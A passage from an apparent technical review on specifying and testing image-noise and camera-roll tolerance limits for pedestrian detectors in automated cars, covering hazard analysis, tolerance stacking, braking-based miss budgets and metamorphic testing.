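| Usage | Wear and accidents in service | A displaced camera, scratches, dirt |
| Environment | Outside conditions | Darkness, glare, extreme temperature |
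| System interaction | Effects of the rest of the car | Windscreen distortion, unstable power supply, electrical interference |

The next step is to identify which camera outputs each factor disturbs: the frame rate, the number of dropped frames, or the intensity or position of the pixels. Only changes in intensity and position alter the content of an image. Image noise changes intensity and rotation changes position, but mud can also alter intensity without adding random error, and a curved windscreen can move pixels without rotating the picture. Limits on σ and the roll angle θ therefore cover only some of the factors, and dirt and distortion need separate requirements.

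Li, Chan and colleagues also measured how two factors, obstruction of the view and windscreen distortion, affect object detection. They chose these because both are always present and neither depends on the other. They applied each alone and then both together, and the combined loss of performance did not equal the sum of the separate losses.

In the earlier lidar study, Chan and colleagues simulated heavy rain (7 mm per hour) and a blockage of 5 of the sensor's 32 lasers on one scan of a road. With either disturbance alone, a grouping program could still pick out the obstacles. With both, most of the obstacles disappeared or became unrecognisable, even at 5 to 10 metres. This was a single scan, with settings chosen to make the effects as large as possible, so it shows only that this can happen. That is reason enough to test noise and roll together as well as separately. A requirement should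 cover every combination of σ and θ up to their respective limits.

### Searching for hazards that the list leaves out

A P-diagram of the camera covers little of the scene in front of it, and the list of 30 factors omits irregular cases such as reflections that create ghost images. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues searched more widely, using the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Analysts divide a system into parts, list each part's parameters, and combine every parameter with a set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". For each combination, they ask what it could mean and what harm could follow.

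Zendel and colleagues divided computer vision into seven parts, from the light sources through the air and the objects to the camera and the algorithm. They combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations, and a year's work on these produced 947 meaningful entries. For example, "less" combined with the camera's exposure means a shorter exposure than expected, so less light reaches the sensor and detail is lost. In the published *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, "no" combined with the number of light sources results in an image made up of thermal noise. An engineer could use the same method to combine the camera's viewing direction with "where else" to describe a crooked mounting, or with "temporal periodic" to describe a vibrating one. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, a later dissertation on the method, reports more than 1,000 entries in the checklist.

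To use the list, an engineer writes down the detector's task and operating conditions, removes entries that cannot apply, and rewrites vague ones to fit the task. The engineer then looks for each remaining hazard in the test images. When six experts did this for stereo vision, they kept 289 of the 947 entries. KITTI, a German driving dataset, contained only 76 of those, and many sensor effects were missing from all three datasets they examined. A good score on a popular dataset may therefore be weak evidence that a detector tolerates camera faults.

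The areas the experts marked were harder for software. Six stereo algorithms made between 1.05 and 2.23 times as many errors there as in the images overall, while randomly placed patches of the same size were no harder than average. But an entry such as "less exposure" doesn't specify an amount, so the checklist can help find hazards missing from a requirement but can't be used to set a limit.

Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023) extended the study to lidar in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* and found that cameras and lidar share many risk factors. A safety engineer therefore cannot relax the camera's limits merely because the car also has lidar as a backup.

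### From a list of factors to a set of conditions

The position paper *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-stage method for turning such a list into requirements.

1. Experts choose the noise factors that matter for the task and drop those that affect only frame rate or dropped frames. They give each factor a few discrete states, such as "false" and "true" or "normal", "low" and "high", and note which factors tend to occur together. A vehicle impact, for instance, goes with a displaced camera.
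2. For each of the five groups, they list every possible combination of states in a grid, leaving out contradictory ones. Each row is one situation.
3. They attach each situation to a performance requirement as a condition under which it must hold. They call each condition a POD, meaning a bounded subset of the operating context.

The example table has 22 factors. Its grids contain 72 situations for piece-to-piece variation, 36 for change over time, 108 for usage, 12 for the environment and 24 for system interaction. A car can have an old camera, a dirty lens and a dark road all at once, so a complete set has to combine the groups:

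72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 ≈ 80.6 million situations

At 100 images a second, testing each of them on 1,000 images would take about 25 years.

The dependencies barely reduce the number of combinations. Only the Usage grid is smaller than the full product of its states, with 108 rows instead of 144, and this reduction matches a single rule, that an impact always displaces the camera. The grid still includes a scratched lens without any obstruction, although the factor table links the two. Strictly enforcing all three links within the group would leave 70 rows, but the total would still be 52 million combinations.

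Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical situations to future work. For rotation, an engineer can avoid much of the problem by grouping factors by their effect on the image. Misalignment, a vibrating mounting, a displaced camera, a vehicle impact and the car's own movements can each be true or false, which gives 32 combinations, but their only effect on roll is to change one angle. The tester can vary that angle regardless of its cause. Noise sources similarly combine into σ, at least where the Gaussian approximation holds. For the remaining factors, about 20 well-chosen situations can include every pair of states at least once. Such a set would cover pairs like the rain and blocked lasers in the lidar example, but it could miss a failure that needs three factors.

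In Shahbeigi and colleagues' example requirement, a car 50 metres from a crossing has to detect the pedestrians on or near it and locate them correctly. The usage grid adds camera conditions to this requirement. In the first row, nothing is wrong with the camera. In the third, the lens has a light scratch. In the last, the car has had an impact and its camera is displaced, contaminated, heavily obstructed and badly scratched.

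Requiring the same performance in that last row makes little sense, so the engineer has to exclude the row from the ODD or give it a weaker requirement, such as detection at a shorter distance in a slower car. The definitions of the states are also circular. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest calling a scratch "low" if the network can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection. Light scratches would then count as "high" for a poor detector, and every detector would meet a requirement to tolerate "low" scratches. The states need definitions that depend only on the camera.

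### Turning the labels into numbers

The published framework has only labels, with no angle for "misalignment: true" and no σ for low illumination, and the industry has no agreed numbers to fill in. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), written for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, reports interviews held in 2020 with nine organisations, mostly car makers and suppliers. All nine tested degraded sensors, but there was no standard method. Stowe and colleagues therefore had to create their own high, medium and low levels, working down from extreme samples.

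*Benchmarking the Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Automated Driving* (2024) defines three severity levels for each of 19 kinds of camera degradation, to benchmark networks that label every pixel. These levels make a named degradation testable, but an engineer still has to show which levels a particular camera reaches.

We start with "misalignment: true" and assume that the camera maker and the car maker together guarantee that the camera is within 1.0° of level when it leaves the factory, and that calibration measures its actual roll to within 0.2°. The real figures are in suppliers' specifications. If the detector receives uncorrected images, it has to tolerate the full 1.0°. If software first straightens each image by the measured angle, only the calibration error remains. In both cases, we add the half degree of drift that *MambaFusion* treats as realistic. The table also includes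 the body roll and the banked bend calculated earlier, because the detector responds to the total rotation.

| Source of roll | Images as they come | Straightened images |
|---|---|---|
| Mounting tolerance | 1.0° | – |
| Calibration error | – | 0.2° |
| Drift since calibration | 0.5° | 0.5° |
| Subtotal: "misalignment: true" | 1.5° | 0.7° |
| Body roll | 1.4° | 1.4° |
| Sideways slope of the road (6%) | 3.4° | 3.4° |
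| Total | 6.3° | 5.5° |

The road contributes more to the first total than the camera does. Restricting the ODD to roads with a drainage slope of at most 2% would lower that total to 4.0°, while a perfect, drift-free camera mounting would lower it only to 4.8°.

For low illumination, the engineer needs to know how many electrons a pixel collects in the darkest scene in which the car may drive. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* describes a simulation that links ambient light and exposure time to pixel noise, but the noise formula given earlier is enough for a rough figure. The dim night pixel in the earlier example collected 30 electrons, where 100 electrons counted as white and the read noise was 3 electrons. In the next table, the conditions worsen one at a time, again with assumed values.

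| Conditions | Total noise (electrons) | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Typical camera, dim street | √(30 + 3²) = 6.2 | 0.062 |
| Read noise at its specified maximum of 5 electrons | √(30 + 5²) = 7.4 | 0.074 |
| Also a hot sensor, with 10 electrons of dark current | √(30 + 10 + 5²) = 8.1 | 0.081 |
| Also half the light and twice the gain (50 electrons count as white) | √(15 + 10 + 5²) = 7.1 | 0.141 |

A poor, hot camera raises σ by about 30%, and halving the light then raises it by another 75%. An ODD that specifies only "night" therefore leaves σ almost undetermined. It has to include a minimum light level, preferably measured where pedestrians walk. The resulting σ is only a starting point, and the engineer should confirm it by measuring the noise in processed images from a hot camera at that light level.

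Whether a detector performs adequately depends on more than light level. *Performance Limitations Analysis of Visual Sensors in Low Light Conditions* tested detection on a proving ground with controlled lighting and examined five environmental factors, including illuminance.

With these numbers, a row that combines misalignment, vehicle movement and low illumination becomes something a tester can use:

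> When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall find the pedestrians on or near it at every combination of image noise σ from 0 to 0.14 and roll angle from −6.3° to +6.3°.

The original requirement also demands the pedestrians' correct position, which needs a separate and much tighter limit on pitch.

### Adding up tolerances

Adding every contribution at its largest value gives the worst case. Designing for it is safe if the list is complete and each part stays within its limits, but such a case can be very rare. For example, the assumed mounting tolerance of 1.0° might come from four joints: sensor to camera housing, housing to bracket, bracket to windscreen, and windscreen to car. If each can be off by 0.25°, the total reaches 1.0° only when all four are at their limits in the same direction.

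Engineers often combine such errors statistically instead, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.5°

This halves the tolerance, but some cars will exceed it. If each joint's error follows a normal distribution and its limit lies three standard deviations from the centre, 0.27% of cars have a roll of more than 0.5°. That is 2,700 cars in a fleet of a million, and their cameras are tilted on every trip.

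The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent and centred on zero. If a production fault shifts each of the four joints by 0.05° in the same direction, the share of cars beyond 0.5° rises from 0.27% to 3.6%. A statistical limit therefore needs supporting measurements from the production line.

Road slope should be added in full rather than under the square root, because every car that uses a banked bend meets the full slope. In a fast bend, body roll can partly cancel the slope, because the body leans outwards while the banking tilts the car inwards. This does not happen when a car takes the same bend slowly.

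Shot noise, dark-current noise and read noise are independent random errors in the same pixel, so their variances add, and the square root in the noise formula does not understate the total noise. But each camera has a fixed amount of read noise, so the formula should use the largest value the specification allows, as the table above does. Otherwise, the noisiest cameras in the fleet will exceed the limit on every dark road.

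For roll, the limit can be set from the worst case, which is half a degree more than the statistical figure for the mounting. A detector trained on rotated images can plausibly tolerate several degrees. Pitch error is a problem even when its components are added statistically. Suppose it consists of the same 0.2° of calibration error and 0.5° of drift, which come to 0.7° in the worst case and 0.54° statistically. With the camera 1.4 m above the road, the system could place a pedestrian 50 metres away anywhere from 35 to 89 metres in the worst case, and from 37 to 75 metres by the statistical figure. Both ranges are too wide for the car to rely on when braking.

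## Setting the limits from what the vehicle must do

A car that has to stop for a pedestrian must detect them while there is still room to brake. Noise and rotation can delay or prevent that detection, so an engineer can set the tolerance limits at the highest levels of noise and rotation at which the car still stops in time. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes a general form of this approach. A hazard analysis determines how much crash risk is reasonable, and the perception requirements then specify a detection range, a permitted uncertainty and a time limit for each driving scenario.

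The distance at which the car needs a reliable detection is

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the car's speed, t the time it takes to confirm the detection and start braking, and a the deceleration. A disturbance that makes the detector miss several images in a row lengthens t. At 60 km/h, every extra second uses up 17 metres.

### Stopping for someone at a crossing

The requirement to find pedestrians from 50 metres away, used as an example in the previous section, comes from a study by the supplier Bosch and the University of York. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) start from the rule that the car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. Their car drives at up to 60 km/h on British roads, in daylight and changing weather, with a stereo camera that takes 30 images a second. To keep the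 case simple, they assume that people cross only at the crossing and that anyone within a metre of it intends to cross. From this they derive five requirements for the detector.

| Requirement | Reason given |
|---|---|
| At 50 m, find the pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position | The car needs about 50 m to stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road |
| Miss no pedestrian in more than 1 of 5 images | Computing power is limited, and the next component ignores changes that last a single image |
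| Locate pedestrians to within 50 cm | This leaves a sufficient safety margin |
| Perform as required in every situation within the ODD | Outside the ODD, the car switches to a fail-safe mode or to manual driving |
| Perform as required despite defined component failures | Parts wear out, and lenses get scratched |

The last two requirements cover noise and roll but contain no numbers. The first three define what "perform as required" means, so a tester can raise σ or the roll angle until the detector fails one of those three. The limit is the last value at which it met all three.

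The 50 metres do not match the assumed braking rate. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking slows a car by roughly 20 km/h each second. A car at 60 km/h then stops in 3 seconds, at an average speed of 30 km/h, and covers 25 metres. The other 25 metres could be a safety margin, but the paper does not list one. The braking rate could also be a mistake, since a car that loses 10 km/h each second takes 6 seconds and exactly 50 metres to stop. That rate would also be more comfortable, because losing 20 km/h each second is more than half the acceleration of free fall, which passengers would feel as hard braking.

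The difference matters for noise. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) gives a formula for the number of images a car can take before it has to brake. If r is the distance left over after subtracting the braking distance, and f the number of images per second, the car gets

k = r · f / v

images, rounded down. With 25 metres to spare, k is 45, and a detector that noise disrupts for a whole second can still recover in time. With nothing to spare, k is 0. The detector then has to be sure of the pedestrian before the car reaches the 50-metre mark, when the person is even smaller in the image.

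The 50 cm limit on position has no derivation, and it makes more sense across the road than along it. Half a metre sideways can be the difference between standing on the kerb and being in the car's path. Along the road, it is only 1% of the distance to a pedestrian 50 m away, and a single camera mounted 1.4 m above the road could achieve that accuracy only if its pitch were known to within 0.016°. The stereo camera in the study avoids most of this problem.

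### What the crossing study could test

Gauerhof and colleagues trained a detector on JAAD, a public set of pedestrian videos filmed from cars, and checked it against their requirements. The log-average miss rate was 29.03% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. For people in full view, the rate rose from 7.96% at heights of 100 to 200 pixels to 20.22% at 75 to 100 pixels and 46.78% at 50 to 75 pixels. For people 50 to 75 pixels tall who were more than three quarters hidden, it was 62.18%.

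These figures suggest the detector was nowhere near good enough, though LAMR can't be compared directly with "1 in 5". The test was also easier than the requirement. Most pedestrians in the videos were much closer than 50 metres. With the camera Dollár and colleagues used, someone 50 metres away is 36 pixels tall, smaller than anyone in these results. The ODD also included fog and British crossings, but the data included neither.

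Gauerhof and colleagues could not assess the 1-in-5 rule because they had no software to evaluate the detector over successive images. They also could not assess the requirement on component failures. The JAAD videos came from consumer cameras, and a test of wear would have needed either images from worn sensors or a validated simulation of wear, neither of which existed. Noise and roll are easier to test because a tester can add both to existing images.

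The study requires annotated boxes in training data to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the tightest box around the person. If developers rotate training images and use the enlarged boxes described earlier, the box for a person who fills a 40 × 100 pixel box like an ellipse exceeds this limit at a roll of about 2.5°.

### From failures per hour to accuracy per image

The crossing study specifies how often the detector may miss someone but not how often the car may fail to stop. A survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, found little work that systematically derives requirements for a learned component from those of the whole system. The most explicit numerical attempt, *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), concerns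 lane markings. It considers a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane at 31 m/s (112 km/h), and derives the network's requirements from the car's.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Car | Leaves the safe part of the road with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Misjudges the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 m for over 143 images in a row with a probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
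| Lane detector, as calculated | Classifies at least 97.3% of images correctly |
| Lane detector, as adopted | Classifies at least 88.9% of images correctly |

The step from the second row to the third allows for errors that persist. If the detector gets one image wrong, it is more likely to get the next, very similar image wrong too. The study assumes that the error probability p grows by 5% with each image and that the probability of a full run of errors must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its result follows from multiplying the 143 probabilities:

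p · 1.05p · 1.05²p · … · 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

which gives p = 0.027, or an accuracy of 0.973.

This calculation breaks down halfway through the run. From the 76th image on, 0.027 multiplied by the growth factor exceeds 1, so it cannot be a probability, and by the last image it is about 27. If the values are capped at 1, an error rate of 24% satisfies the same bound. The preceding step also has a gap. The study's other figures imply 100 images a second, or about 2,500 runs of 143 images an hour. If each run had a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 320 times the budget. The paper leaves its full derivations to later work, which may supply the missing steps.

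Shahbeigi and colleagues then lower the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889, which permits four times as many errors. They say they balanced the calculated value against safeguards elsewhere in the system and offline validation results. A safeguard can justify a lower figure if someone quantifies it. For instance, the car may extrapolate the lane from earlier images for up to 0.94 seconds, and an engineer could calculate how many errors that covers, but the paper does not. Validation results are a poor reason to lower a requirement because they measure the detector's performance, not the accuracy the car requires.

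The adopted accuracy limit of 0.889 also has no effect, because the study separately requires the detector to find more than 91.0% of lane markings and to be right about more than 99.5% of those it reports. Any detector that meets both requirements has an accuracy of at least 0.906.

The form of the requirement is more useful than its numbers. The requirement specifies a context, a measured quantity, a threshold, the number of images over which the threshold applies, a permitted probability of failure, and the confidence in that probability. For a pedestrian detector, σ and the roll angle belong in the context. According to the study, the permitted probability does not cover failures that a particular input triggers every time, and developers have to eliminate these.

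### From a miss budget to a maximum σ and roll

To get from a requirement on misses to a limit on noise and roll, an engineer needs a miss budget and a measured performance curve. For the budget, we take the 1-in-5 rule as Borg and colleagues adapted it for SMIRK, where 99% of five-image sequences have to meet it. If the detector misses a person in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the share of sequences that comply is

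(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴

The detector would comply in 99% of sequences at p = 0.033, so it may miss up to 3.3% of pedestrians per image. If it missed 20%, it would comply in only 74% of sequences.

The curve has to come from tests on pedestrians at the required distance, at many combinations of σ and roll. Since no published data exist for people 50 metres away, the following formula is invented to show the calculation:

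miss rate = 0.01 + 5σ² + 0.0005θ²

with θ in degrees. On clean, level images, this detector misses 1% of pedestrians, which leaves 2.3 percentage points for noise and roll together.

| Roll the detector must tolerate | Largest permitted σ |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.068 |
| 2° | 0.065 |
| 4° | 0.055 |
| 6° | 0.032 |
| 6.3° | 0.025 |
| 6.8° | 0 |

Misses caused by noise and by roll count toward the same allowed miss rate, so an engineer who tests noise only on level images and roll only on clean ones would set both limits too high. A detector that just passes with noise of σ = 0.068 alone and with roll of 6.8° alone would miss 5.6% of pedestrians when both occur together.

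The camera and roads assumed in the previous section can produce σ = 0.14 and a roll of 6.3°. Under those conditions, this detector would miss 13% of pedestrians. The makers could improve the detector, improve the camera, or slow the car down. A person at half the distance covers four times as many pixels, and by the signal-to-noise formula given earlier, the detector can then tolerate about twice the σ. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the car brakes at 10 km/h per second, slowing from 60 to 42 km/h halves the braking distance to 25 metres and raises the permitted σ at 6.3° from 0.025 to about 0.05. The permitted σ would reach 0.14 at roughly 25 km/h. A speed limit for dark roads can therefore replace a noise limit that no detector could meet. Slowing down helps much less with roll, because a person appears tilted by the same angle at any distance.

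### Misses that come in a row

The calculation above assumes that misses are independent from one image to the next. Under that assumption, a detector that misses 20% of pedestrians per image has a 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 probability of missing the same person five times in a row. But suppose a tilted camera causes all the misses. Because the tilt is the same in every image, the detector may miss the same 20% of pedestrians every time and detect the rest. The probability of five misses in a row is then 0.2, more than 600 times as high, although the miss rate per image has not changed.

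Many calculations of this kind assume that a detector's errors in successive images are independent. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) makes this assumption explicitly when it calculates how many images a detector needs to find a person. At a miss rate of 20%, the average is 1.25 images, but if the tilt makes the detector miss someone in every image, no number is enough. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of a Caltech doctoral thesis, uses a detector's error rates at different distances to calculate the probability that a car stops correctly at a crossing. It multiplies the probabilities for successive steps and leaves errors that persist over several images to future work. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) argues that a model of detection errors should distinguish short gaps in detection from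 long ones.

A requirement can directly limit how many images in a row the detector may miss. *The missing link* (2021) considers a car that is braking for a stopped vehicle and takes 10 images a second. Its tracker loses the vehicle at the ninth consecutive miss, and the car stops braking. After five more misses, even an emergency stop comes too late, so the limit is 14 misses in a row, or 1.4 seconds. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same limit in a safety case.

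For a pedestrian the budget would have to be smaller, because someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers more than 2 metres in 1.4 seconds and may change direction. The tracker also helps only after a first detection, so it can't help if a tilted camera hides a person from the start.

Independent misses hardly ever use up a budget of 14, since even at a miss rate of 50% the probability of 14 in a row is 0.00006. Persistent misses make the limit on roll much stricter. Suppose the safety analysis allows the detector to overlook a pedestrian on one approach in 10,000, and every miss that roll causes lasts for the whole approach. In the invented formula, a roll of θ degrees adds 0.0005θ² to the miss rate. This has to stay below 0.0001, so the largest permitted roll is 0.45°, compared with 6.8° from the same formula when the misses were independent.

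The limit lies between these two figures. As the car approaches, the person grows in the image and the background changes, so a detector that misses the person at first may still detect them in time. Measuring how often this happens requires tests on whole approaches with a tilted camera, but nearly all the evidence on roll described earlier comes from single rotated photographs.

Noise can cause persistent misses too, because a person in a dark coat is hard to see in every image. Suppose the detector's miss rate is 1% for 95% of people and 60% for the other 5%, who wear dark clothes. The average miss rate is about 4%. If every person had that miss rate, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be about 10⁻²⁰. With the two separate rates, it is 0.0008 for people in dark clothes and 0.00004 across all pedestrians. So an average miss rate isn't enough to set a limit on noise either, and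 the engineer needs the rate for the people who are hardest to see.

### Counting the misses that matter

Most misses do not lead to a crash, because the person is far away or not in the car's path. For motorway driving, *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimated that 19.9% of severe perception errors could cause the whole vehicle to fail. By that estimate, the perception system may make about five severe errors for every failure the car is allowed. A test that counts every miss equally could therefore set the limit on σ unnecessarily low, or too high if good results on harmless cases outweigh a few dangerous misses.

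Distance is the simplest way to separate the pedestrians a car must detect from those it can miss. *From Evaluation to Verification*, by Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, measures the greatest distance up to which a network finds every pedestrian in the test set. The network labels individual pixels, and a pedestrian counts as found if the overlap (IoU) between the predicted and true pixels reaches a threshold. In 486 simulated images with 1,196 pedestrians, the distance was 54 metres at a threshold of 0.15 and 33 metres at 0.5. An engineer could repeat the measurement at increasing noise levels σ and set the limit where the distance falls to the 50 metres the car needs. At the 0.5 threshold, this network falls short of 50 metres even without added noise. The nearest missed pedestrian determines the distance, so a larger test set will usually give a shorter one, and a single annotation error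 can change the result. Lyssenko and colleagues traced an apparent miss at about 52 metres to a fault in their own data.

Other measures account for the car's speed and path. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) predicts where each object will move and gives more weight to those that come closer than a safe distance. It also considers how long the detector takes to find each object. *EPSM* (2025) combines the time to collision with the likely severity, which depends on the type of object. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) leaves out hidden objects and those that barely affect the car's plans. It treats a position error as unsafe if the detector overestimates an object's distance by more than a set amount. A single camera makes this kind of error when the car's nose dips under braking.

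*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores a missed object by the hardest braking it would demand, and a false detection by the speed the car loses because of it. The braking score is easy to apply to noise that delays detection. A car at 60 km/h must brake at 2.8 m/s² to stop within 50 metres. If noise delays the detection until the person is 30 metres away, the car must brake at 4.6 m/s², and at 20 metres it must brake at 6.9 m/s², which is more than many wet roads allow. The engineer can choose the hardest acceptable braking and set the noise limit at the σ where late detections start to require more. The engineer then doesn't have to decide how many misses in five images are too many.

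Few of these measures have been compared with collisions, even simulated ones. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) validates one of them against the collision rate in simulated driving. That measure checks whether the predicted box fully covers the real object as seen from the car.

A safety measure also has to count unnecessary stops. In the Caltech chapter, the car must stop if and only if a pedestrian is waiting. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* shows that under such a rule, the detector that finds the most pedestrians does not always make the car safest. For example, if an engineer lowers the confidence threshold to compensate for noise, the car will also brake more often when no pedestrian is there.

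The chapter also points out that a planner does not need a correct count of pedestrians. If five people stand together at a crossing and noise hides two of them, the car still stops. Counting groups instead of individuals would therefore allow more noise, as long as the planner can treat everyone in a group as being in the same place.

### Requirements without a known planner

The weights in these measures depend on where the car is going and what the pedestrian will do, and the detector's developers may know neither. Mori's doctoral thesis, *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving* (Darmstadt, 2024), derives requirements that do not depend on a particular planner. An object counts as relevant if, under worst-case assumptions about its movement and the car's, it could restrict what the car may do. In nuScenes, a large driving dataset, only 10% of moving objects were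 irrelevant by this test. Most of the irrelevant objects were more than 50 metres away, but some objects beyond 100 metres were relevant. Weighting by relevance therefore relaxes the limits very little if engineers don't predict what people will do next.

Mori's requirements for relevant objects differ sharply from those of the crossing study. The table compares them for a pedestrian 50 metres away.

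| | Crossing study | Darmstadt thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | No more than 1 in 5 images | None after the first 150 milliseconds |
| Distance | Within 50 cm | Up to 7.5 m too short, never too long |
| Sideways position | Within 50 cm | Up to 5° (4.4 m) too close to the car's heading, never too far from it |

The thesis allows large errors, but only in the safe direction. If the car underestimates the distance to a pedestrian, it brakes too early, which is safer than overestimating the distance and perhaps braking too late. For a single camera 1.4 m above the road, the distance rule would permit up to 0.28° of uncorrected pitch with the nose up and none with the nose down. A sideways error of 4.4 metres can shift a pedestrian's estimated position from the pavement to the middle of the lane, so a car that follows the sideways rule will often stop when nobody is in its path. The table does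 not show these unnecessary stops.

Mori took the sizes of the permitted errors from experiments on human perception, not from braking distances. These experiments suggest that people recognise objects within about 150 milliseconds and judge distances to no better than 15%. Mori reasoned that people manage to drive despite these errors. To check this reasoning, Mori altered the objects in nuScenes within the permitted limits and fed them to a network that predicts how vehicles will move. If the predictions became no worse, the errors were presumably harmless. The distance limit passed this check, but the check did not confirm the 5° limit or the rule that errors must be in the safe direction. Mori did not test speed this way.

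Existing detectors fell far short of these requirements even without added noise or rotation. Mori tested two lidar detectors and one camera detector, which produced 0.72 to 0.82 safety-relevant failures per object even when errors in the unsafe direction counted the same as others. With the direction rule, nearly every object had at least one failure. A detector that fails on clean images has no tolerance range under this method.

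Mori also examined whether a second detector could make up the difference, assuming a perfect combination that is right whenever either detector is right. The combination reduced failures, but by less than it would have if the detectors had failed independently, and pairing a camera with lidar was not substantially better than pairing two lidar detectors. So if a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 10% of pedestrians, an engineer can't assume that together they miss only 1%, because they would still miss 10% if both missed the same people.

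## Testing and proving that a detector stays within its limits

After setting limits on noise and rotation, an engineer still has to show that the detector works everywhere within them. Testers usually run the detector on many altered images and count its failures, which can show that failures are rare but can't rule them out. Verification researchers try to prove that no change up to a certain size can alter the output. They have done this for some small detectors, and for some small classifiers on images rotated by several degrees, but not for a full-sized detector on images as large as those from a car's camera.

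### Comparing two outputs instead of using labels

Metamorphic testing compares the detector's output on an altered image with its output on the original. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes it as an answer to the oracle problem, which arises when testers have no independent record of the correct output. The method needs no annotated boxes, so testers can use any ordinary driving footage. Hu and colleagues' prediction-preservation requirement is a metamorphic relation between the two outputs.

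The noise and rotation requirements drafted at the start become metamorphic relations once "the same detections" has a definition that a program can check. The boxes for the two images must pair off one to one, and the IoU of each pair must reach a chosen minimum. For noise, the tester compares the boxes directly. For roll, the tester first moves each box from the original image to its expected place. The rotation matrix given earlier moves the centre, and if the person fills the box roughly as an ellipse does, a box of width w and height h becomes

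w′ = √(w² cos²θ + h² sin²θ)

h′ = √(w² sin²θ + h² cos²θ)

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) lists relations that ChatGPT wrote for vehicle perception. The relation for sensor noise specifies neither a σ nor a permitted loss, and SMIRK's broadest robustness requirement also omits both.

Rotating an image in software leaves empty triangles at the corners. The tester can crop them out, but a 1280 × 960 image rotated by 5° then keeps at most 1151 × 863 pixels at the same aspect ratio, a loss of about a fifth of the picture. The original image needs the same crop, and the test has to exclude anyone cut off by it in either version. Filling the corners avoids this loss but can affect the result. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) varied only the filling in a test with small photographs and up to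 2.5° of yaw. They could prove that a classifier's answer stayed the same for 34% of the images with black filling and 42% with mirrored filling.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) point out in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* that successive rotations do not add up exactly, because of interpolation and rounding. Rotating an image by 2° and then by 3° gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 5°, so a tester should make every rotation from the original image. If a test combines rotation and noise, the noise has to be added after the rotation, because the commonly used bilinear interpolation would reduce the σ of independent noise to about two thirds of its original value.

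If a person appears in one output and not in the other, at least one output is wrong, because the same people are in both pictures, but the test doesn't show which. *DeepTest* (2017) checked how well such violations identify real errors, using networks that steer a car from camera images. On altered images that violated the relation, the mean squared error against human-labelled steering angles was 0.41, compared with 0.035 on the originals, so the typical error was more than three times as large. Part of this gap is due to the selection method, because the relation picks out the images on which the steering strayed furthest. *DeepTest* also warns that violations under rotation are not always faults, since nobody can tell the right steering angle for a scene turned by 30° without looking at it. Pedestrian detection is easier to check, because geometry determines where each box should go.

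A variant of the method can also reveal people whom a detector would miss in both images. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) describes a program that pastes an object into a real photograph and compares the detections before and after. The program revealed tens of thousands of errors by commercial detection services. A tester who pastes in a pedestrian knows where that person is, and so can count misses as well as inconsistencies.

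### How much a run of passes proves

If a detector's true miss rate is p, the probability that it finds the pedestrian in all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if the detector passes every test, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/n. A thousand passes in a row therefore support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.3%, but not that it is below 0.1%.

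A real detector will miss someone in a long test, and the bound then rises to about 4.7/n after one miss and 6.3/n after two. The budget from the previous section allowed the detector to miss 3.3% of pedestrians per image. A test would show with 95% confidence that the detector meets this budget if it missed none of 90 people or at most 23 of 1,000. Unlike the pass rule in the 2022 human-performance study, this test gives a good detector a fair chance of passing. Showing that a detector meets the other budget, one overlooked pedestrian in 10,000 approaches, would take 30,000 approaches without a failure.

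All this holds only if the tests are independent, and distorted copies of one scene are not. A thousand noise patterns on a picture of someone in a white coat at noon say almost nothing about someone in a dark coat at dusk. Statisticians describe the overlap by a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the results for two copies of a scene are unrelated and 1 if all copies of a scene pass or fail together. With m copies of each scene and N images in total, the test is worth about

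N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tests. The table applies this to 100 scenes with 1,000 noisy copies each.

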